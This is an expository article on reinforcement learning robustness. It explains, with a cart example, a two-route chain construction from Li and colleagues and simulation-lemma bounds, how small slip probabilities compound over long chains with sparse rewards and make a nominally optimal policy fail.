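# Why a policy that is optimal in its model can fail after small changes in transition probabilities when rewards are sparse

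## Policies, transition probabilities and sparse rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of choices whose results depend partly on chance. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act, is based on MDPs. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. An algorithm can compute an optimal policy for a given MDP, but that policy is optimal only for the probabilities in the model. If the real probabilities differ, even by one percentage point per step, it can do much worse than a policy that was only slightly worse in the model. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) gives a small example of this and calls the sparseness of the reward its "key ingredient". To judge that diagnosis, we need to define a few terms, including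 what counts as a small change and what counts as a failure.

### The parts of a Markov decision process

Suppose a delivery cart must cross a courtyard to reach a loading dock on the far side of a drainage channel. It can get there in one step over a plank across the channel, or in two steps on a path that goes around the channel through a corner square.

The *states* are the situations that the model distinguishes: start, corner, dock and channel (where the cart ends up if it falls off the plank). The *actions* are the options in each state. At the start these are "plank" and "path", and at the corner there is only "forward". The *transition kernel*, P(s′ | s, a), is the table of probabilities of each next state for every state and action. The *reward* is a number attached to each transition, here 1 for arriving at the dock and 0 for everything else. Once the cart is at the dock or in the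 channel, it stays there and receives no further reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the cart got there.

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step late and 0.81 if it comes two steps late. Lobel and Parr (2024) note in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that 1 − γ can also be read as the chance at each step that the process stops and gives no further reward. 1/(1 − γ) is a rough measure of how far ahead rewards affect the plan, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

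A *policy* π chooses an action in each state. It may randomise or use the full history, but neither is necessary for optimality in an MDP with a known kernel. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the standard proof that some policy with one fixed action per state is optimal from every starting state.

The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

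V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + … ], starting from state s.

The expectation averages over all the courses that a run can take, in proportion to their probabilities under the policy and the kernel. If the plank never fails, the plank policy has value 1 at the start and the path policy has value 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. (Some tasks stop after a fixed number of steps H, and the value is then usually the plain sum of the H rewards. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP*, work with tasks of that sort.)

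Nobody has to list every possible course of a run to find the best policy. The *Bellman equation* ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can come next. In words: the optimal value of a state is the highest figure that any available action achieves for the expected immediate reward plus the discounted optimal value of the next state. In symbols:

V⋆(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V⋆(s′) ].

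For the cart, we work backwards from the dock. The corner has value 1 because the next step reaches the dock. At the start, "plank" gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and "path" gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the optimal value is 1 and the optimal action is "plank". For a fixed policy, the equation has no maximum and becomes a linear system with the solution V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r, where P now holds the state-to-state probabilities under that policy and r holds the expected immediate rewards.

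Some authors use costs instead of rewards and look for the policy with the lowest expected total cost. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, and since E[X] = −E[−X], minimising expected cost is the same as maximising expected reward. Li and colleagues use costs, so a value of −1 in their example is a return of 1 in the terms used for the cart. Their worst case is the highest expected cost, which corresponds to the lowest expected return.

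### The nominal model and the environment

The kernel that the planner takes as true is the nominal kernel. Together with the states, actions, rewards and discount factor it makes up the *nominal model*, and the best policy in that model is the nominal optimal policy. The environment in which the cart actually runs has a kernel of its own. For the courtyard the two might look like this:

| State and action | Next state | Probability in the nominal model | Probability in the courtyard |
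|---|---|---|---|
| start, plank | dock | 1 | 0.99 |
| start, plank | channel | 0 | 0.01 |
| start, path | corner | 1 | 1 |
| corner, forward | dock | 1 | 1 |

The cart falls off the real plank once in a hundred crossings, but the nominal model doesn't include falls. This extra chance of leaving the intended route is the slip probability, δ.

In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) use *reality gap* for the difference between a simulated environment and the real one, and *performance gap* for the resulting difference in a given policy's expected return. In the courtyard, the reality gap is confined to the plank, so the plank policy has a performance gap of 0.01 and the path policy has none. Aljalbout and colleagues also point out that a perfect simulator is neither attainable nor necessary, since a policy can transfer well if it is insensitive to the simulator's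 errors.

One source of the difference is limited data. When the kernel is unknown, the usual procedure, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes it, is to draw N sample transitions for every pair of state and action, use the frequency of each next state as its probability, and solve the resulting MDP as if it were exact. If the true slip probability is 0.01, the chance that a record of 100 plank crossings contains no slips is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimated slip probability is then exactly zero, and the planner gets the nominal column of the table. With 300 crossings the chance is still about 5%. Grand-Clément notes that value depends on the entries of the kernel in a rather complicated way, so a policy's good performance under the estimated kernel does not show how well it would do under others, even close ones.

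Simplified simulators are another source of error in transition probabilities. *Physical AI* (2026), a text on robots that learn partly in simulation, distinguishes between wrong parameters and missing mechanisms in a simulator's dynamics. It lists unexpected slip among the typical symptoms and recommends a simple test: replay identical commands in simulation and on the hardware, then compare the responses. As Aljalbout and colleagues explain, real contact between surfaces alternates between sticking, slipping and separating, and friction varies with speed. Simulators replace all this with point contacts and linearised friction to keep the computation fast. They mostly leave out debris and uneven ground or reduce them to simple random noise. Deliberate abstraction can also cause errors in transition probabilities, even in a model without physics. For example, a planner that lumps "on the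 dry half of the plank" and "on the wet half" into one state uses a single slip probability, although the courtyard has two.

A kernel that was right when someone measured it can also be wrong a year later, because parts wear, surfaces change with the temperature, or customers want different things. In *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the dynamics drift after an operator has calibrated a simulator to historical data and computed a policy in it. Regular recalibration may miss the drift, because the new data cover only the actions that the current policy takes. In their example, a shop that keeps placing its old orders and sells out learns that it sold everything it stocked, but not whether a larger order would have sold too. Similarly, the records of a cart that always takes the path contain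 no crossings, so they would not show that the plank had rotted or that someone had replaced it with a proper bridge.

These sources call for different responses. More data reduces estimation error, and the planner can put a confidence interval around each probability, which is one way to build the uncertainty sets used in robust planning. If a simulator doesn't model slipping, running it for longer will never produce a slip. With drift, older data are less informative about the current transition probabilities. Dong and colleagues add another source, deliberate attack, in which an adversary chooses the change.

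### How far apart two kernels are

To call a change "small" one needs a distance between probability distributions. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₛ′ | P(s′) − Q(s′) |.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one into the other. On the plank, the nominal distribution over (dock, channel) is (1, 0) and the real one is (0.99, 0.01). Both absolute differences are 0.01, so the distance, which is half their sum, is also 0.01. In general, adding a slip probability of δ to an otherwise certain step changes its distribution by a total variation distance of δ.

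Without the factor of one half, the same sum is the L1 distance, here 0.02, so a figure of 0.01 means different things in different papers. Chi and colleagues state the radius of their main uncertainty set in total variation, which puts the courtyard at radius 0.01. Dong and colleagues use L1, which puts it at 0.02. Lobel and Parr also bound the error in L1 but convert it into overlap, the probability that the two distributions have in common. Overlap equals 1 minus half the L1 distance, which is 0.99 for the plank.

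Some of these definitions don't cover outcomes with a nominal probability of zero, such as the fall into the channel. Chi and colleagues write total variation as a formula that divides by the nominal probability of each outcome, and Dong and colleagues assume that every nominal probability is positive (mostly for technical convenience, they remark). The plain sum of absolute differences is still defined when a nominal probability is zero, which is a reason to prefer it for slips that the nominal model leaves out.

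Total variation measures how much probability moves but not where it goes. If a slipping cart landed on the corner square instead of in the channel, the distance would still be 0.01, but the plank policy's value would be 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999, so the loss would be a tenth as large.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A reward is *sparse* when it is zero for nearly every transition and the return depends on reaching one or a few events. A *dense* reward arrives throughout the task, as it would if the cart received a little for every square closer to the dock. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the standard sparse case, a goal-directed reward that is nonzero only when the agent reaches the goal and the episode ends. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that rewards are also sparse for language models trained on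 human feedback, typically arriving only at the end of a whole sequence.

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, found that only a handful of the papers that discuss sparse rewards define the term, and proposed a definition. The *reward density* of an MDP is the share of its transitions whose reward exceeds the base reward, which is typically zero. Rewards are sparse if the density is above zero but far below one, though there is no fixed threshold. One of their grid worlds has 101 transitions, 3 of which lead to the goal, so its reward density is about 0.03.

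However, the return can depend on a single event even when a large share of transitions give a reward. In the nominal courtyard, two of the three transitions out of the start and the corner give a reward, so rewards are not sparse by this count. Yet every run receives its whole return from one arrival at the dock, or receives nothing. Adding a hundred idle squares to the courtyard would lower the density of rewards to a few percent without changing that dependence. The dependence matters more than the density for understanding how an optimal policy fails.

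Most of the literature on sparse rewards is about how they make learning hard, because a learner gets no signal until it reaches the goal by chance. A planner that already has a transition kernel does not face this problem, because the Bellman equation carries the value of a distant reward back to the start however rare the reward is. Even for learning, reward density is a poor measure of difficulty. When Molinghen and Lenaerts removed up to four unrewarded transitions from their grid world, the density rose, but random exploration over 200,000 steps reached the exit less often.

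### Lower value, changed rank, collapse

Changing the transition probabilities can affect a policy in three ways, and the cart example illustrates all three. The plank policy has value 1 − δ and the path policy has value 0.9 throughout.

At δ = 0.01 the plank policy's *value falls* from 1 to 0.99, but it is still the best policy. Its *rank changes* above δ = 0.1, where the path becomes better. At δ = 0.11 the plank policy still yields 0.89, only 0.01 less than the path. A *collapse* is the loss of more than half the value a policy has in the nominal model. The plank policy collapses only if the slip probability is above one half.

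*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) similarly separates a policy's value from its rank. It defines the sim-to-real gap as one policy's score in simulation minus its score on hardware, and includes a separate criterion that methods ranking highly in simulation should also rank highly on hardware. If every method lost a fifth of its score on hardware, their order would stay the same. Even a collapse in value need not put another policy ahead. If the dock closes, every policy's value drops to zero, so the nominal optimal policy is still as good as any other.

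A collapse in the nominal optimal policy's performance is damaging when another policy would still have done well. Dong and colleagues prove that this can happen. There is a problem in which, under the worst kernel in the uncertainty set, the nominal optimal policy does worse than a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, by a margin that does not shrink to zero. This is an existence result, so it does not show how common such problems are.

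Grand-Clément proves that the return is a continuous function of the kernel, so for any fixed task and policy, a small enough perturbation leaves the value almost unchanged. The proof cuts the return off after H steps, which leaves a polynomial in the entries of the kernel. The neglected tail is at most r_max γᴴ/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest absolute reward. A policy can still fail after a small change because continuity does not limit how steep the polynomial can be. For the plank, the polynomial is 1 − δ, so a slip probability δ of one percent lowers the value by one percent. The cart can slip on only one step of the plank, and each additional step where it could slip would raise the polynomial's degree by one.

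## A two-route example in which the optimal choice fails

If the cart had to cross a hundred planks laid end to end, it would have a hundred chances to fall. *Robust Policy Mirror Descent for Controlling Uncertain Markov Decision Process* (Li, Zhao and Lan, 2022) uses a chain like this to explain why a planner should worry about small errors in transition probabilities. (This is the first version of *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process*, which contains the same example.) The example has only one decision, so every value has a short formula.

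### The two routes

The agent starts in a state S₀ with two actions. *Right* gives a reward of 1 immediately, and nothing happens after that. *Left* gives no reward and takes the agent to the first of k chain states. Each chain state has a single action, which moves the agent to the next state. The only reward on the left route comes with the move from chain state k − 1 to chain state k.

Li and colleagues state the two payments as costs of −1 and −(1 + ε)γ^(−k+1), where ε is a small positive number such as 0.01. With the signs reversed and n = k − 1 for the number of moves along the chain, right pays 1 and the last move of the chain pays (1 + ε)γ⁻ⁿ. That payment comes n steps after the decision, so discounting multiplies it by γⁿ, and the nominal values are

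V(left) = γⁿ · (1 + ε)γ⁻ⁿ = 1 + ε,  V(right) = 1.

For example, with γ = 0.99 and n = 100, the reward at the end of the chain is about 2.76, which is worth 1.01 at the start after discounting. Left is therefore optimal in the nominal model, by a margin of ε.

In the second environment, each of the n moves along the chain succeeds with probability p = 1 − δ. Otherwise the agent lands in a side state, stays there for good and receives nothing. The step from S₀ into the chain is still certain, and so is the payment for going right. The agent gets the distant reward only if all n moves succeed, which gives

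V_δ(left) = (1 + ε)(1 − δ)ⁿ,  V_δ(right) = 1.

The two kernels differ by δ in total variation distance at every chain state where a slip is possible, however long the chain is. A planner who judges the model by its error per transition would therefore consider it equally accurate for short and long chains.

### A slip probability of one percent

With ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives the following values. Right is worth 1 in every row.

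| Exposed steps n | Chance of reaching the reward | Value of left | Value of tossing a coin between left and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 0.99995 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.957 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.611 | 0.806 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.370 | 0.685 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.007 | 0.503 |

Left is already the wrong choice at n = 1, because 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, but the loss is only 0.0001. The loss grows with the length of the chain. By the 69th exposed step, left has lost more than half of its nominal value, which is a collapse in the sense defined earlier. At 100 steps, 63% of runs end in a side state, and at 500 steps, fewer than 7 in 1,000 reach the reward.

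For short chains, the proportional loss is close to nδ. At n = 10 this estimate is 10%, and the true figure is 9.6%. At n = 100 the estimate is 100%, which is too high because an agent that has already slipped cannot slip again. The geometric formula accounts for this because each further step removes only one percent of what remains.

The fall in value depends on n and δ, but whether it changes the best choice also depends on ε. Suppose left were worth 2 in the nominal model instead of 1.01. With a 1% chance of slipping at each step, left would remain the better choice up to 68 steps, and at 100 steps it would be worth 0.73. If left were worth 10 in the nominal model, it would also lose 63% of its value at 100 steps, but it would still be worth 3.66 and the agent should still go left. The loss matters in the original example because the other route was worth nearly as much in the nominal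 model.

### Worse than a coin toss

Li and colleagues point out that left ends up worse than a policy that picks left or right with equal probability. The value of that policy is the average of the two routes:

V_δ(coin) = ½ · (1 + ε)(1 − δ)ⁿ + ½.

With only two actions, one is "worse than random" whenever it is worse than the other, because the average of two unequal numbers is always above the smaller one. This is true even at n = 1, where the shortfall is 0.00005. The size of the shortfall is more informative. It is half the difference between right and left, so it grows towards ½ as the chain gets longer. A long chain is thus a concrete case of the existence result that Dong and colleagues prove.

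Going right is *ε-optimal* in the nominal model, meaning its value is within ε of the best achievable. It is also optimal in the perturbed environment whenever (1 + ε)(1 − δ)ⁿ is below 1, as it is in every row of the table. Li and colleagues present the example as a trade-off between planning efficiency and robustness, and compare it to the tension between accuracy and robustness in supervised learning. With 100 exposed steps the trade-off is very uneven, because choosing right loses 0.01 if the nominal model is correct and gains 0.63 if the moves slip one percent of the time.

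A planner does not need to be especially cautious to prefer right on those terms. Suppose it assigns probability q to the perturbed kernel and 1 − q to the nominal one, and maximises expected return. It should go right if q times the gain exceeds (1 − q) times the sacrifice. This requires q above 1.6% for n = 100, about 10% for n = 10, and 99% for n = 1.

### How much error the decision tolerates

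The two routes are equally good when (1 + ε)(1 − δ)ⁿ = 1. Solving for δ gives the slip probability at which the choice flips:

δ* = 1 − (1 + ε)^(−1/n) ≈ ε/n for small ε.

The approximation follows from (1 + ε)^(−1/n) = exp(−ln(1 + ε)/n), where ln(1 + ε) is close to ε and the exponential is close to 1 − ε/n. For ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the exact threshold is 0.0000995, or about one slip in 10,000 moves. The nominal choice therefore remains optimal only while the slip probability per step is below about its margin divided by its horizon. A given slip probability δ reverses the choice once the chain is longer than about ε/δ steps. With a margin of 0.1 and a slip probability of one percent, the choice remains optimal for chains of up to nine steps and fails at ten.

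*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls such a margin the *action gap*, the difference in value between a state's best and second-best actions. The paper's stability theorem shows that small errors in action values can change the optimal action only in states where this gap is small. In the two-route example, the start is the only state with more than one action, and its gap is ε.

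The theorem concerns errors in values, but the planner's error is in probabilities, and the chain turns that into an error in value. A slip probability of δ makes the nominal value of left too high by (1 + ε)(1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ), roughly nδ, and the choice flips when this exceeds ε. With a gap of ε = 0.01, left remains optimal for slip probabilities up to about 0.0099 when the chain has one step, but only up to about a hundredth of that when it has a hundred steps.

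Left is the better choice as long as the agent completes the whole chain with a probability above 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%, regardless of the number of steps. Someone testing the route end to end would need about 300 crossings without a slip, a result that would occur only 5% of the time if the true success rate were exactly at the threshold. Someone who instead calculates the success rate from a table of transition probabilities must know the entries to within ε/n on average, because the Bellman equation multiplies them together.

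### What the construction assumes

Li and colleagues chose the details so that the failure would be as plain as possible. The formula rests on five conditions:

- The two routes are nearly tied in the nominal model.
- The agent cannot recover from a slip.
- It has no choices after the fork.
- The errors all point in the same direction.
- The final reward grows by a factor of γ⁻ⁿ to offset discounting.

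Near-ties are plausible. Many routes on a grid have the same length, so exact ties are common, and with ε = 0 any slip that affects only one of the tied routes breaks the tie. Dong and colleagues ran experiments on a small grid with one rewarded cell and moves that succeed with probability 0.9. When they perturbed the transitions, some of the policies that had been optimal became suboptimal.

The size of the loss depends far more on the agent's inability to recover from a slip. Suppose a slipping agent stayed where it was and could try again on the next step, with the same slip probability, chain length and single distant reward. A slip would then delay the agent by one step, and each move would multiply the value of left by (1 − δ)/(1 − δγ) instead of 1 − δ. With γ = 0.99, n = 100 and ε = δ = 0.01, left would be worth 0.99985. Right would still be better, but only by 0.00015 instead of 0.63.

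Because the chain has no choices, the agent also cannot correct course. In a richer environment, an agent that slipped off the route might find another way to the goal. A policy computed with the Bellman equation would often include that way, because the computation assigns an action to every state in the model, even those the agent should never visit. Extra choices along the route would help less, because a planner would not choose a slower, safer step if its model treated the ordinary step as certain to succeed.

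The errors all point downwards partly because the nominal model gives each move a success probability of 1. The true probability cannot be higher, so every possible error is a slip that the planner left out. With less extreme probabilities, errors can offset one another. Suppose the model gave each of 100 moves a success probability of 0.99, while the true values alternated between 0.98 and 1. Each entry would still be wrong by 0.01, but the chance of completing the chain would fall only from 0.366 to 0.364. The example needs errors that accumulate, as they do when a simulator omits the same mechanism at every step.

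The factor γ⁻ⁿ is the least natural part of the example. Without it, the reward at the end of the chain would be 1.01, which at γ = 0.99 is worth 0.9999 after a single chain move, so the nominal planner would go right. The first row of the table has the same number because slips of one percent reduce the value of left exactly as extra discounting by 0.99 per step would. Ordinary discounting therefore steers planners away from long routes to distant rewards, at least to some extent, and the factor γ⁻ⁿ cancels that effect by making the reward grow with the length of the chain. The size of the reward depends heavily on γ. For a chain of 100 moves, it is 2.76 at γ = 0.99 and about 38,000 at γ = 0.9, compared with an immediate reward of 1 for going right. Both of these end-of-chain rewards are outside the range of 0 to 1 that Li and colleagues assume for costs in the rest of their paper.

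### The authors' diagnosis

Li and colleagues name sparseness as the key ingredient, then say they believe the same mechanism is "one of the few important factors" behind the brittleness of existing reinforcement learning applications. The example proves that a nominal optimal policy can fail in this way, but how often real systems fail for this reason is an empirical question that a constructed example cannot answer.

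The two papers they cite do support the narrower point that sparse rewards are widespread. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks. They explain that a goal with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an object is in its place, naturally leads to a sparse reward. They also mention that contact between objects is hard to model and makes the system sensitive to small errors, which is close to the concern about transition probabilities. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used a navigation task in the video game environment VizDoom, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for finding a vest in a map of nine rooms and nothing otherwise. An optimal policy needs about 350 steps from the farthest room.

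If each of those steps carried a 1% chance of an irreversible slip, the agent would find the vest in only 3% of runs. But an agent that takes a wrong turn in a building can usually walk back, and an episode in this task lasts up to 2,100 steps, six times the length of the route. The task has the sparse reward and long horizon of the two-route example but not its dead ends. Both papers are also mainly about learning, like most of the literature on sparse rewards, so they are weak evidence about how a finished policy performs when the transition probabilities change.

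The example alone cannot show how much of the loss is due to sparseness, because the left route has a single reward at the end whatever the values of n, δ and ε. Measuring this would require spreading the same nominal value along the chain and comparing the results.

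## How small transition errors add up over many steps

The two-route example gives the loss for one particular chain. For an arbitrary MDP, the standard result is the *simulation lemma*, which bounds how much a policy's value can differ between two models when their transition distributions each differ by at most δ in total variation. Kearns and Singh introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) to determine when a model that an agent builds by exploring an unknown environment is accurate enough to plan with.

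According to Lobel and Parr, the 2002 version limited the error in each transition probability, while later work limited the error of each whole distribution instead. With 1,000 possible next states, an error of only 0.001 in each probability can add up to a total variation distance of 0.5.

### The recursive proof

Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both models. The highest possible value is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Let V be the value of a fixed policy under the kernel P, V̂ its value under the kernel P̂, and E the largest difference between the two in any state. Both values satisfy the Bellman equation for that policy, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

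V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σₛ′ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V(s′) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The first sum is the effect of using the wrong distribution for a single step. The two distributions disagree about at most δ of the probability, and moving that probability from the best state to the worst changes the value by at most δ/(1 − γ). The second sum is an average of the differences in later states, so it is at most E. Therefore E ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γE, and solving for E gives

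E ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

Lobel and Parr state this bound with an added term for errors in the rewards. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 99. Every value lies between 0 and 100, so the bound rules out only differences above 99. At δ = 0.02, the bound is 198, nearly twice the largest possible difference.

The recursion gives such high figures because it adds the same δ at every step. After t steps, its bound on the total variation distance between the two state distributions is tδ, and the discounted sum of these bounds, Σₜ γᵗ · tδ, is exactly γδ/(1 − γ)². Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, but with δ = 0.01, tδ reaches 1 at step 100 and keeps growing, because the bound also counts slips by agents that have already slipped.

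No error arises until one replaces the terms of the recursion by their worst cases. In slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson gives the simulation lemma as an exact identity for action values. The version for state values is

V − V̂ = γ (I − γP̂)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V.

The inverse matrix contains the expected number of visits to each state under P̂, with later visits discounted. The total error is the sum of the one-step errors in each state, weighted by these discounted visits. The weights always sum to 1/(1 − γ), so replacing every one-step error with the largest possible one gives the recursive bound.

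### The overlap between two state distributions

Lobel and Parr get a better bound by tracking the probability that the two models still have in common. Let mₜ(s) be the smaller of the two models' probabilities of being in state s after t steps, and let Mₜ be the sum of mₜ(s) over all states. Both models start in the same state, so M₀ = 1.

Each model has at least mₜ(s) of its probability in s. The two kernels agree on at least 1 − δ of the distribution over next states from there, so at least (1 − δ)mₜ(s) moves to the same next states in both models. Summing over s gives Mₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − δ)Mₜ, and hence

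Mₜ ≥ (1 − δ)ᵗ.

This is an inequality because runs that have come apart may later arrive in the same state, which increases the overlap.

The next step is to turn overlap into value. At step t, the shared probability Mₜ earns the same expected reward in both models. The remaining 1 − Mₜ earns at most 1 per unit of probability in one model and at least 0 in the other. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ, and discounting and summing over all steps gives

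|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ Σₜ γᵗ [1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ] = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 this is 100 − 50.25 = 49.75. Other values of δ, again with γ = 0.99 and a highest possible value of 100, give the following bounds:

| δ | Recursive bound | Overlap bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

Lobel and Parr show that the recursive bound is the linear approximation to their overlap bound around δ = 0, so the two nearly agree for small errors. As a share of the highest possible value, the overlap bound is γδ/(1 − γ + γδ). It reaches one half when γδ = 1 − γ, which means that slipping is about as likely as stopping if 1 − γ is interpreted as the chance that the process stops at each step.

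No smaller bound is possible, because Lobel and Parr give a pair of models that differ by exactly this amount. Each model has two states, and the agent has no choices. The first state pays 1 at every step and the second pays nothing. In one model the agent stays in the first state forever, which is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. In the other it moves to the second state with probability δ at each step and never returns, which is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)), or 50.25 at δ = 0.01. The exact identity shows where the recursion goes wrong here. The one-step error in the first state is γδ × 100 = 0.99, and the slipping agent makes 50.25 discounted visits to that state, so the difference is 49.75. The recursive bound counts 100 visits. (The rewards in this worst case are as dense as they can be, so a large error in value does not require sparse rewards.)

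Lobel and Parr also treat tasks that last H steps without discounting. The recursive bound is then δH(H − 1)/2, and theirs is H − [1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ]/δ. With 100 steps and δ = 0.01, the recursive bound is 49.5 and theirs is 36.6, out of a possible 100.

### From a wrong value to a wrong choice

The simulation lemma compares the same policy in two models. A planner needs a different comparison, between the policy it chose in the nominal model and the policy that would have been best in the environment. Lobel and Parr bound this loss by twice the bound on a single policy's value error. The loss has three components:

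loss = (how much the nominal model undervalues the better policy) + (how much it overvalues the chosen policy) − (the chosen policy's nominal advantage).

The nominal advantage is never negative, because the planner chose the policy with the highest nominal value. Dropping it therefore cannot lower the total, and each of the other two terms is at most the single-policy bound, so the total is at most twice that bound. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the doubled bound is 99.5, and the highest possible value is 100. Unlike the single-policy bound, the doubled bound cannot be tight for all values of γ and δ, because it exceeds the highest possible value whenever γδ is greater than 1 − γ.

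In the two-route example with 100 exposed steps, the nominal model overvalues the left route by 0.64 and values the right route correctly. It rates left 0.01 higher than right, so choosing left loses 0.63 in return. More generally, if the nominal model leaves out a kind of slip that can only lower returns, it never undervalues a policy. The first term is then zero or negative, so the bound does not need doubling.

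### One reward at the end of n steps

Now suppose that the only reward is a single payment of 1 after n transitions. Only one term of the sum in the overlap bound remains, so ignoring discounting, the loss is at most

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ nδ.

The second inequality holds because the chance of at least one slip cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step. The first inequality is an equality for a chain without recovery, such as the left route.

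If the policy is certain to reach the reward in the nominal model, it can lose more than half of its value only if nδ exceeds ½. For small δ on a chain without recovery, this happens at nδ ≈ 0.69. With a slip probability of one in a thousand, that takes about 690 steps, and with one in a million, about 690,000. (The certainty matters. A policy that reaches the reward only 2% of the time in the nominal model can lose half its value to a single error of one percentage point.)

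Müller's classical paper *How Does the Value Function of a Markov Decision Process Depend on the Transition Probabilities?* (1997) leads to the same estimate. For tasks with a finite number of steps, it bounds the change in the optimal value recursively. When transition error is measured in total variation, each step adds at most δ times the *span* of the value function, the difference between its highest and lowest values. With a single final reward of 1, the span is at most 1, so the optimal value changes by at most nδ over n steps. The span is often much smaller than the 1/(1 − γ) used in the simulation lemma, because many MDPs have no state whose value reaches the theoretical maximum or minimum.

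Müller considers total variation less suitable for many problems than the Kantorovich metric, which also accounts for how far the probability moves. He uses the Kantorovich metric to show that the optimal value in an inventory problem depends continuously on the distribution of demand. He also proves that if one model's transitions are worse than another's in a suitable ordering, a policy that is optimal in the worse model earns at least as much in the better one. So if a planner overestimates the chance of slipping, its policy's true value is at least the value it computed.

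### Bounded rewards and growing rewards

Discounting limits the loss on long chains. A reward of 1 after n steps is worth γⁿ at the start, so the discounted loss is at most γⁿ[1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ]. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this bound is largest at n = 69, where it is 0.25. On longer chains the agent is more likely to slip, but the discounted reward is smaller. After 500 steps, a reward of 1 has a nominal value of only 0.0066.

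Kearns and Singh express the same limit as a *horizon time*, the number of steps after which all later rewards together are worth less than a chosen amount. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the rewards after step 460 are worth less than 1 in total, compared with a maximum of 100 over all steps.

For a fixed γ below 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the overlap bound goes to zero with δ at the same rate in every MDP, regardless of the number of states or the length of the chains. In *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, Csáji and Monostori (2008) prove a related result, that the optimal value is *Lipschitz continuous* in the transition probabilities. This means that it changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in those probabilities. The constant can be large. In the recursive bound it is γ/(1 − γ)², which is 9,900 for γ = 0.99.

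In the two-route example, any δ above zero, however small, makes the left route nearly worthless if the chain is long enough. This is consistent with the bound because the final reward grows with the length of the chain. At γ = 0.99 the reward is about 2.8 for 100 steps and 154 for 500 steps, so no single limit on rewards covers all the chains. If rewards could not exceed 2.8, left would be the nominal choice only for chains of up to about 100 steps, and with the length limited, the loss would vanish as δ goes to zero.

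A collapse doesn't require large rewards if γ is close enough to 1. At γ = 0.9999, the 100-step chain needs a final reward of only 1.02, and a slip probability of one percent reduces the value of left from 1.01 to 0.37. The example requires nδ to be of order one and the discounted distant reward to be worth about as much as the nearby one.

### Long-run averages and absorbing states

Without discounting, the overlap bound no longer limits the loss in a task that goes on forever. In Lobel and Parr's two-state pair, an agent that never slips receives an average reward of 1 per step over an infinite run. If it slips with any positive probability, it eventually enters the state that gives no reward and stays there, so its average is 0. The average therefore drops from 1 to 0 as soon as δ exceeds 0, and no bound on the loss that shrinks to zero with δ can hold.

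The jump appears only when the average is taken over infinitely many steps. With a slip probability of one in a million, the average over the first 10,000 steps is still about 0.995. Over 100 million steps it is about 0.01. Kearns and Singh use the reverse example, where an agent starts in a state with no reward and has a small probability Δ of moving to a state with high reward forever. The long-run average is high, but the agent's average takes on the order of 1/Δ steps to start approaching it. They conclude that any statement about average reward in finite time must account for how quickly the chain settles down, which they measure by its *mixing time*.

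If the agent can return from the bad state, the jump disappears. Suppose it returns to the rewarding state with probability 0.1 per step, so that it misses 10 rewards on average after each slip. With a slip probability of 0.01, it spends one eleventh of its time in the bad state, and the average reward is 0.909. If the return probability is also 0.01 lower than the model assumes, the average reward is 0.9.

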